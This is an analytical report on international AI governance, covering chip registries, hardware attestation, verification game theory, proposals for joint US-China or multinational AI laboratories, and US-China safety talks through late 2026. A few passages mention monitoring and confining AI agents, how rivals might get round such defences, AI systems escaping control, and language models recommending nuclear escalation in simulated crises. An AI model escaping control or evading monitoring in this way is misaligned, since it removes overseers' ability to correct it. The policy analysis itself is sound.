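Chip registries would work much like uranium accounting. Manufacturers would record every advanced chip, owners would report where it went, and inspectors would check a random sample. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, with those AI inspectors might need.

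Inspecting a small sample of chips can be enough to detect cheating. Suppose a country declares a million chips but has moved 20,000 of them to a secret site. Inspectors who ask to see 150 chips chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing, provided the country cannot fake serial numbers or quickly move chips back.

Registering chips depends more on record-keeping and hard-to-copy identification than on new science, so governments could start soon with newly made chips. The main weakness is chips that never entered the register. Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023, and analysts expected it to ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Inspectors could trace many of these through sales records, but not all of the smuggled ones. They would also have to watch chip factories to stop governments from making unregistered chips.

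### Checking what the chips are doing

Some AI chips already contain part of what inspectors need. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a tamper-resistant record of its work, a method called on-chip attestation. The record might confirm, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced related features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial with Anthropic.

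On-chip attestation would give inspectors the clearest view, but it is the furthest from ready. The government under inspection would own the chips and could attack them with no time limit. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Governments would also have to trust records signed by chips that a rival's companies had designed, and inspectors cannot examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

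Separate monitoring devices avoid the worst of these problems because both governments can work from the same simple, open design. One kind records a sample of the data passing between chips, and another measures the power they use. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, and the best data recorders would require redesigning the equipment around the chips.

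Inspectors could also check a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save intermediate results as it trains a model, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches on their own chips. If their results roughly match the saved ones, the developer probably did the work it described. Researchers still need better tests to catch a developer who invents the intermediate results.

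Power meters then help show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips can do a million chip-days of work in 100 days. If its chips were busy throughout but its declared runs need only 800,000 chip-days, the other 200,000 are unexplained. But if the inspectors' estimate can be wrong by 5 per cent of the total, they could miss 50,000 chip-days, the work of 500 chips. In a data centre with a million chips, the same error could hide the work of 50,000 chips.

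Technical methods for verifying compliance still seemed to be at an early stage in 2026. The Institute for Progress's call for a fully verifiable data centre suggests that nobody had one. Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading type of verification hardware, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for the wider field after a 2025 announcement.

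### People, satellites and spies

Verification methods that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on its Gemini models, so a large secret project would involve many people who might reveal it. Inspectors could interview staff and compare their answers, and governments could let employees report violations to them privately.

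The main limit on verification is that a government can restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer as AI does more of the engineering. Even a big programme can stay secret for a long time. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989, 17 years after Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons.

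Satellite images are most useful for showing inspectors where to look. They are already good at revealing large data centres, from their buildings, power supplies and heat, but they cannot show what the chips inside are running. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement, because a government could build underground or spread the work over many small sites. Two thousand H100s would need roughly three megawatts, no more than many factories use.

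National intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its government's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its sources, so smaller countries would have to trust a great power's claims. Agencies also make mistakes, as the CIA did in predicting when the Soviet Union would first test an atomic bomb.

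Combining several weak verification methods can make a violation likely to be detected. If three methods each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower, because the same security service would be hiding the violation from all three. But each method makes the others harder to defeat. A government tampering with its chips, for example, would need engineers, and one of them might report it.

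### Inspection without giving away secrets

Coe and Vaynman point out that the openness needed to prove compliance may also help a rival attack, which is a serious problem for agreements to limit AI. If inspectors need to see more than a state can safely show, the two sides cannot agree, even if both want the limits. States have reason to fear inspections, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Iraqi military communications.

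Someone inspecting an AI model might copy it. Data centres may also do work for armies and spies, and a monitoring device could contain hidden tools for espionage or sabotage. Revealing the locations of data centres is probably less dangerous, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

Cryptography could let a government prove what it did without showing its data to the other side. As a data centre runs, its chips or network devices turn the data they handle into short codes called cryptographic commitments. A code does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The operator gives the codes to the inspectors and keeps the data. Later it sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together. Computers there check the data against the codes and run the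 agreed tests, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the building.

This would make it much easier to inspect a model without stealing it, but it would not help inspectors find an undeclared data centre. They would still have to enter the declared ones to make sure nobody had bypassed the devices. The neutral data centre would also be a very attractive target for spies. Harack and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to secure it, and expect limits on AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of effort.

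The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led that report, notes that a scheme suitable for road-traffic data may be impractical for state secrets. In April 2026, *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) was still describing what new tools could do. Cryptography eases Coe and Vaynman's problem in principle, but governments have not yet shown that it works on a rival's most valuable systems.

### Why agreements have a clock

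Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By this standard, detecting and responding to a violation of an AI pause must take less time than the violator needs to gain a significant advantage from it (the breakout time).

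In Gan's "Agreements Have a Clock", breakout time starts at 12 months and shrinks as both countries add chips during the pause. If inspectors take six months to notice a breach and the leader takes two months to restart, the eight-month response is fast enough at first. After one year, breakout takes 8.6 months and the response is barely fast enough. After two years, breakout takes 5.7 months and the response is more than two months too slow.

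Gan also calculates how likely detection must be to make cheating unattractive. In his example, each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs to each country are therefore:

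- mutual restraint: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- a race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- an undetected breakout: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2

If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up in a race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent. As breakout time shrinks, inspectors have fewer months to find anything, so that 32 per cent chance becomes harder to maintain.

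| Months into the pause | Breakout time in months | Cost of monitoring to each country | Value of restraint after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Monitoring costs more than that once breakout time falls below 6.9 months, so the agreement lasts only 18.9 months.

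Changing one of Gan's illustrative assumptions at a time moves that date a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month instead of being immediate | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
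| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race instead of 50 | 10.8 |
| The leader's own breakout time also shrinks as it adds chips | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| AI takes 36 months to get through takeoff at full speed instead of 18 | 19.1 |

In the model, the leader loses if the follower overtakes it during the pause. Yet in Gan's calibration, a leader that ignored a breakout and waited out a 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI better than top human scientists, at about month 40, because the follower slows down once it has nobody to copy. If only finishing first matters, a breakout by the follower is not decisive, and how soon it could overtake the leader is much less worrying.

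The agreement can fail whether a race is more or less dangerous than in the example, which gives it a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's simulations, the chance is 80 per cent, and the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After about six months, safety research makes a race survivable enough for the threat to restart to be believable, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If the risk is 28 per cent, restraint is worth so little more than racing that the agreement fails almost immediately.

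### Is a one-in-three chance of detection enough?

Advocates argue that verification can be useful without being perfect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that methods that are incomplete on their own could together form an effective system. Amodo, writing in a newsletter that campaigns for government funding of verification tools, claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that these tools could let the US and China pace AI without naively trusting each other.

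Gan's 32 per cent chance of detection supports them, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Deterring a more ambitious government, one that valued control at 8 instead of 4, would take a 50 per cent chance of catching it. Reducing a cheat's chance of success to 10 per cent would require each country to give up about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from restraint.

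How reliable verification must be depends on how much harm a single missed violation could do. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the nuclear balance between the superpowers, so deterring most cheating was enough. If one hidden project could produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, governments would need to prevent nearly all breakouts, which these methods cannot yet reliably do. An agreement with imperfect verification is therefore more worthwhile while AI systems are still far from superintelligence, because a missed violation would do less harm.

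False alarms are another danger, and Gan's model leaves them out. If inspectors had a 2 per cent chance of raising one each month, they would probably raise at least one within three years. A government that restarted development at the first alarm could destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, from a request for an explanation to a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of the suspect data centre.

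### What better algorithms do to compute limits

As algorithms improve, a compute limit has to fall to keep the same models out of reach. If it fell by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the threshold for the ban in MIRI's treaty would drop from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is below the level at which monitoring now begins. Within three years, the exemption for owners of up to 16 chips would have to shrink to less than one chip. Inspectors might then have to monitor individual computers, because the best gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

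Better algorithms could also make the agreement in Gan's model end sooner. In his example, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows fourfold a year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, and this helped a cheat as much as having three times as many chips, effective computing power would grow twelvefold a year and double about every 3.3 months. In his model, the agreement ends after 10.9 months if computing power doubles every three months.

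Governments could restrict the research itself, but inspectors would struggle to enforce this. They might detect experiments that use thousands of chips, but not a researcher who tests an idea on a few. Publishing all research, as Plan A proposes, would stop one government from gaining a secret advantage in methods, but it would also give those methods to any hidden project.

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably cannot use compute limits to hold back a given level of AI ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Governments that needed more time could also limit chip production, at considerable cost. Harack and colleagues thought verification was possible even assuming that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train large models across many small data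 centres. But inspectors would have to cover the small sites too, which would make monitoring more expensive and, in Gan's model, make the agreement end sooner.

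## Building advanced AI jointly

Governments that cannot reliably inspect each other's data centres could instead pool their chips, money and engineers and build the most advanced AI together. If both sides receive the same system at the same time, neither gains by hurrying, and the engineers can stop to investigate a problem without falling behind a rival.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments fund it until it is the best in the world. Goldstein and Salib think disarmament suits missiles better than AI, because a country that builds fewer missiles saves money, while a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up medicines and economic growth. But AI models are software, so one country can share them with another at almost no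 cost. A promise to exchange models would not work, because either side could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

A joint laboratory solves that problem only while it stays ahead of every other project. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden projects, but a hidden project would matter only if it overtook the joint one, and many of the people who could build it would already be working for the joint laboratory.

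The two countries would also need similar amounts of computing power to run the model, so Goldstein and Salib propose splitting it roughly equally. If the United States had 11 times as much compute as China, the estimate Anthropic cites for tighter export controls, it would have to give up about 45 per cent of its compute to split the combined total equally.

In the earlier worked example, a state gets 0.7 if both sides hold back. If sharing a safe advanced system is worth 0.85 to each, joint development beats holding back only when the project's chance of catastrophe is below about 18 per cent. If racing alone carries only a 10 per cent risk, it is worth 0.90, which is more than even a perfectly safe joint project. Goldstein and Salib say that the only downside of cooperating is "giving up a shot at ruling the world", but a government that thinks its shot is a good one may consider that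 a large loss.

### Who would belong and who would decide

People use the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, for projects that have little in common. In the version Brundage sketches in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, companies and countries would build secure chips and data centres, then work on safety, then scale AI far beyond human ability, and finally distribute the results.

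*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a closed facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes something closer to a company with governments as shareholders, based partly on the satellite organisation Intelsat.

| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | US–China laboratory |
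|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A small coalition of companies and countries, growing over time | Open to all states, perhaps led by the United States and China | Nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, can buy in | The United States and China |
| Votes | Wider consent for riskier decisions, and perhaps some decisions by people chosen at random | No rule given | In proportion to shares, with 52% for the United States. Major decisions need two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | No rule given |
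| Who holds the models | Secure data centres, with commercial rights undecided | The consortium, in a facility cut off from the internet | The organisation, with encrypted pieces held by the founders | Both countries, each with its own version |
| Benefits | Worldwide access, sometimes to weaker versions | Equitable shares for signatories, starting with scientific discoveries | Profits by shareholding, with 10% of shares for countries in good standing | Roughly equal computing power for running models |
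| Outside projects | Expected to fall far behind | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations | Approval needed above 10²⁷ operations, and no AI-related trade for countries that refuse | Expected to stay behind |

MAGIC has the strictest ban, at a threshold a thousand times lower than Forethought's and the same as the one in MIRI's later draft treaty. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. They would build more capable ones only if they succeeded, and would otherwise wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with other policies, including a worldwide cap on compute so that the consortium doesn't have to race. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues suggest something similar in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, but only for the most dangerous tier of AI.

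Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside and do not say who would decide that a model was safe enough to release. They also acknowledge that openness conflicts with security. They propose that nearly every country join the ban but only a few people be admitted to the research, so most members would have to trust the consortium's account of what it was building. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, now emphasizes prohibition.

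Forethought's voting rules are much more specific, and they favour the United States more than they first appear to. With 52 per cent of the votes, it can pass ordinary decisions alone and block any major one. Companies that buy any of the 23 per cent of shares on sale get no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Only the requirement that six of the nine founders agree could then stop it making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that requirement.

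The 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing would also bring a country like Kenya fairly little. Half is divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, Kenya would receive roughly $600 million, or about $11 a person. The American share would come to about $1,500 a person, though Americans would have paid for theirs. Kenyans would be better off than if they faced the risk with no share, but the payment is modest given that they would bear the danger equally.

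### What CERN, Intelsat and ITER achieved

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford large particle accelerators alone. Its researchers confirmed the Higgs boson in 2012, and one of its employees invented the World Wide Web. *AI relevant regulation CERN* reports that 11,175 scientists used CERN's facilities in 2021, including 1,757 from the United States, which is not a member. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* says a binding treaty let the laboratory grow from a modest research facility into the leading one in its field.

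CERN shows that governments can share expensive equipment for decades, but it is a weak precedent for building AGI jointly. As Chatham House notes, it has concentrated on fundamental science. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available, but releasing an AI model that could attack power grids would be reckless. Countries also did not expect a rival to gain a decisive military advantage by finding the Higgs boson first, as they might with AGI. CERN was attractive partly because it was too expensive for one country, whereas the largest American companies can already pay for frontier AI. Cost could become a stronger reason to collaborate if Forethought is right that the largest training run may cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

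Intelsat is a stronger model because governments cared about the technology for commercial and strategic reasons. In the early 1960s the United States was ahead in communications satellites and could have built a worldwide network alone, but it preferred to involve other countries, partly to win over developing nations during the Cold War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the 1964 agreement, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at first and never less than 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points from its partners, which in practice meant some European support. After a 60-day deadlock on certain matters, 8.5 points were enough, though the members made most decisions unanimously.

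Intelsat's members launched their first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union's rival network, set up in 1971, stayed small. Under new terms in 1973, the United States accepted a cap of 40 per cent on its share of the votes, and the American company that managed the network began to hand over management to Intelsat. Intelsat later faced competition from regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

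The United States agreed to eventually give up control of Intelsat because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway. It might not agree to share control of AI, especially if its lead there grew by itself. Forethought's draft treaty postpones a permanent settlement until five years after AGI arrives, or 2045 if that is sooner, and by then the early leader might be strong enough to refuse to renegotiate. Armed forces also kept their own satellites outside Intelsat. If a government kept its own military AI outside the joint project, its rivals would have a reason to do the same, and the race would continue in secret.

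ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has the members that a joint AI project would need. The United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea signed its founding agreement in 2006 and have stayed in through sanctions, trade wars and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Each contributes mostly by manufacturing parts, and all share the resulting knowledge.

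ITER has gone badly as an engineering project. Its members first hoped to switch it on in 2016, and under a plan announced in 2024 experiments would begin in 2034. Costs have risen to several times the original estimate, partly because factories on three continents have to make parts that fit together. The 18-year delay is tolerable because nobody else is close to a working fusion power station, but an AI consortium that fell a year behind an outside company would have lost its purpose. ITER's history therefore suggests that rivals can keep a joint project alive but should let one organisation manage the work. Forethought, which also worries about bureaucracy, would contract development out to one or more existing companies, as Intelsat did.

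### When a member leaves

Every member of a joint project learns how to build the system and keeps that knowledge if it leaves. The United States left an earlier phase of ITER in the late 1990s and came back in 2003, and neither move caused alarm. If China or the United States left an AI project just before superintelligence, the other might consider attacking. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a multilateral project could not stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable.

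One way to protect a joint project's secrets is to divide them. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments and sign agreements not to do similar work elsewhere. Brundage suggests testing whether staff could know only part of each method, but recognises that too much separation could destroy the openness that makes outsiders trust the project. Forethought proposes encrypting the finished model and giving each founder a piece, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures protect the model better than they protect what the engineers know.

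The better protection is computing power. If a member leaves with every method but only a tenth of the project's compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, it is about a year behind. This works when a small member leaves a large coalition. But if the United States and China were equal partners, a break-up would leave both with the same methods and computing power, and the race would restart with neither ahead. The United States would lose the lead that advocates of the entente strategy want to use for safety. China would be in a better position than it is now, which is one reason why Washington would hesitate to form such a partnership and Beijing might not.

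As a separate safeguard against an American walkout, Forethought proposes putting half the data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country kill switches that could shut down all of them. This would work only if American engineers could not disable the switches first, much as Patell and Guest's escrow scheme works only if nobody can take the chips back by force.

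### Power over a single project

Merging the competitors removes some of the checks they place on one another. Whoever controlled the only advanced AI project could have a decisive advantage over every government, including those of the members. Brundage proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading the decisions about it, as governments do with electricity monopolies. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one country, because each member fears the others and will demand safeguards. This is plausible while the members can still enforce the rules, but the safeguards do little for countries outside the coalition.

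The safety case for merging projects depends on how independent their risks are. If five competing projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent. A single merged project could then have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and still be slightly safer than the five together. If the five projects use the same methods and so would all fail for the same reason, the combined risk stays at 5 per cent, and merging helps only by giving the engineers more time.

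A single project may also make fewer discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes keeping development inside companies, with shareholders around the world and stronger government rules. It argues that this is more practical than a project modeled on CERN or Intelsat if AGI is close. Wide shareholding would spread the profits, but it would not stop companies in different countries from racing.

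### Building faster by building together

Pooling talent and chips could bring dangerous systems sooner. Brundage expects progress to accelerate in his third stage, when engineers combine methods that companies now keep secret, and says this would be the most dangerous step if they did it carelessly. Forethought wants training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down at crucial moments. Forethought says it accepts earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it.

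That bargain makes sense only if the members use the lead to slow down. A coalition that had spent $1 trillion and still feared China might not do so. MAGIC avoids the problem by refusing to build anything more capable until its current models are safe, but its safety research could leak too. If its engineers learned to get the same ability from a smaller model, others could use the technique to make the largest models much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want to vet research before sharing it, even with member states.

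*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions of a joint project governments might accept would add little safety, while the useful version, a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, is probably unrealistic. It proposes a treaty on red lines first, then a body to verify compliance. The argument assumes that political will is scarcer than research, which seems right for now. Governments willing to merge their best laboratories could also agree to limit them, which would be simpler.

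### Whose values

The members would have to agree on how their system should behave. Goldstein and Salib propose training one base model and then adjusting it separately for each country's politics and values. The American version could then discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre while the Chinese version avoided it. These adjustments would not settle what either version should do if a government ordered it to help crush a protest or attack the other country. Each government might also suspect the other of building a secret loyalty into the shared model.

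Under Forethought's proposal, members of the joint project would set the AI's basic constraints by a two-thirds vote. One constraint would be that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person, which Xi Jinping and Donald Trump might both dislike. Brundage wants governments and the public to help set the rules. A short list of constraints would be easier to negotiate than a full set of values. Beijing and Washington have already agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Both also have reason to want a system that refuses to help terrorists and accepts correction, though they disagree about who should be able to correct it.

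### What governments proposed in 2026

No government appears to have proposed a joint American and Chinese frontier laboratory by early December 2026. The closest thing to joint development was the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. A consortium of states would own a non-profit laboratory, and other states could join. The organisers value the first phase at over €1 billion, including €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help from companies such as the American chip designer AMD. They have not yet decided how to license the results.

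The seven countries are also considering setting aside 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If these were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and spent a year on one training run, they could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, just over a third of the amount that would require approval under Forethought's design. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 and is meant to reduce dependence on American and Chinese providers. It would therefore add a competitor without restricting anyone else, much like the "Airbus for AI" that Public AI (2025) proposed for middle powers.

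The United States also pools resources with allies, but its aim is to get ahead. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*, relying on a UPI report, says Japan will pay half of the $1 billion budget of the Genesis Mission, an American programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed wider access to computing for scientists, but without any plan for a shared frontier model, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). In September, 22 leaders called for oversight of frontier AI through a UN institution for standards and verification, but did not ask to build anything together, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). China's World AI Cooperation Organization does not have a shared laboratory either.

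### What would have to change

The US government would agree to build advanced AI with China only if it believed it could not safely win alone. It currently believes it is ahead and that the danger is exaggerated, so it sees a joint laboratory as giving away its lead for protection it does not need. A serious accident, or evidence that China had nearly caught up, could change that view. Congress would also have to let American companies share their best models and chips with Chinese engineers, reversing the export controls introduced since 2022.

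A real partnership with Beijing would need something close to the equal terms in Goldstein and Salib's plan, which Washington would find much harder to accept than Forethought's design. Under Forethought's design, China could join only as a non-founding member. Even if it bought all 23 per cent of the shares on sale, the other members would hold 77 per cent of the votes and could pass any major decision without it. If it stayed out but remained in good standing, it would receive about 1 per cent of the shares, though it has about 17 per cent of the world's people. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership likelier, but that would hardly make up for the other terms.

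Either government would also need to be able to withdraw without leaving the other helpless, because an American president could quit the project as earlier presidents quit treaties. Each could keep a reserve of chips, and they could agree in advance on what a departing member could take. A common rival united Intelsat's members. Goldstein and Salib recall that at Geneva in 1985 Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries would cooperate if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev said they would. The same summit produced the call for joint fusion research that led to ITER. Uncontrolled AI could also unite the two governments, but only if both believed in the threat before it arrived.

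## Competing on capabilities while cooperating on safety

Governments that will neither merge their AI laboratories nor limit them can still help each other avoid accidents. Each country keeps trying to build the better AI, but they warn each other about dangerous incidents, compare ways of testing models and perhaps share research on keeping AI under control. This requires little trust, because each country has its own reasons to fear an accident in the other's laboratories. It is also the only kind of cooperation on AI that the United States and China have tried.

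### What rivals can safely share

Some safety research also makes AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, began partly as a way to make AI do what people want. It later became one of the main steps in turning a raw language model into ChatGPT. Researchers had published the method in 2017, so Chinese companies could use it too.

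"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, examines whether working on a subject with a rival would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the rival an opening to do harm. The paper concludes that verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. A protocol here is an agreed procedure, such as the steps a laboratory takes before it releases a model. Considering the same three risks for other kinds of safety knowledge gives a rough ranking of how suitable each is for cooperation.

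| Knowledge | What a rival could gain from it | Whether to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Almost nothing that would improve its models, though it could look for weaknesses in the design | Yes, since both sides must examine the design before they can rely on it |
| Protocols for testing, release and emergencies | Some idea of how the other side's laboratories work | Yes |
| Incident reports | Hints about what the other side's models can do, and perhaps the software flaws they used | Yes, once companies have repaired the flaws |
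| Evaluations | Little from general methods, but test questions about pathogens or hacking could teach the skill, and scores show how advanced a model is | Methods yes, dangerous questions and most scores no |
| Ways of monitoring and confining AI agents | Fewer accidents, and clues to getting round the other side's defences | General methods yes, details of working defences no |
| Alignment training | More reliable models, which also make better products and better weapons | Disputed |
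| Model parameters and working hacking tools | The capability itself | No |

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the think tank Center for American Progress calls on both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and control. It argues that better techniques give no lasting competitive advantage, and that the United States might gain even by publishing alone, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open models used worldwide. The claim about competitive advantage is doubtful, because a company can sell agents that reliably follow instructions to more customers, and an army can give them more dangerous work. Publishing still makes sense if the main concern is that a Chinese system will escape control, but less so if it is how China will use the systems it does control.

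The United States has faced this choice before. It told the Soviet Union about its locks for nuclear weapons, but when China asked for similar help in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon designs. An official who believes China is behind in AI may refuse to share knowledge for the same reason, even if it would make Chinese systems safer for everyone.

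### The official talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

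The Lima statement required little of either side, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also covers only that final decision. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that AI can distort what leaders believe before they decide, through mistaken early warnings or advice that favours escalation. In simulated crises, some language models, including one from DeepSeek, were more likely than others to recommend nuclear options.

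The talks did not resume until 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in principle to talks during Trump's visit to China in May, and Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit in September. At the summit, the two governments established what Washington calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

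The White House did not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing was willing to keep talking but, Sputnik reports, still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum.

It is unclear whether the incident channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in early October that he understood it had begun operating. But in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, and VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it was operational.

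It is also unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date, while the Taiwanese *United Daily News* reported that the governments had agreed to meet in the fourth quarter and later settled on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026), a legal scholar writing for the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the round as upcoming. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced that it had happened or what it produced. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the meeting may have been postponed.

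### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, between the September agreement and the planned round. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Washington had not yet published its own account.

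The most concrete result was the understanding on military AI, but Bessent's description was ambiguous. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes him as saying that people should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

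On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a day after telling Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed globalist regulation. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), he didn't specify what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Shenzhen meeting therefore gave officials more political room for talks but nothing new to implement.

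### Scientists and other unofficial channels

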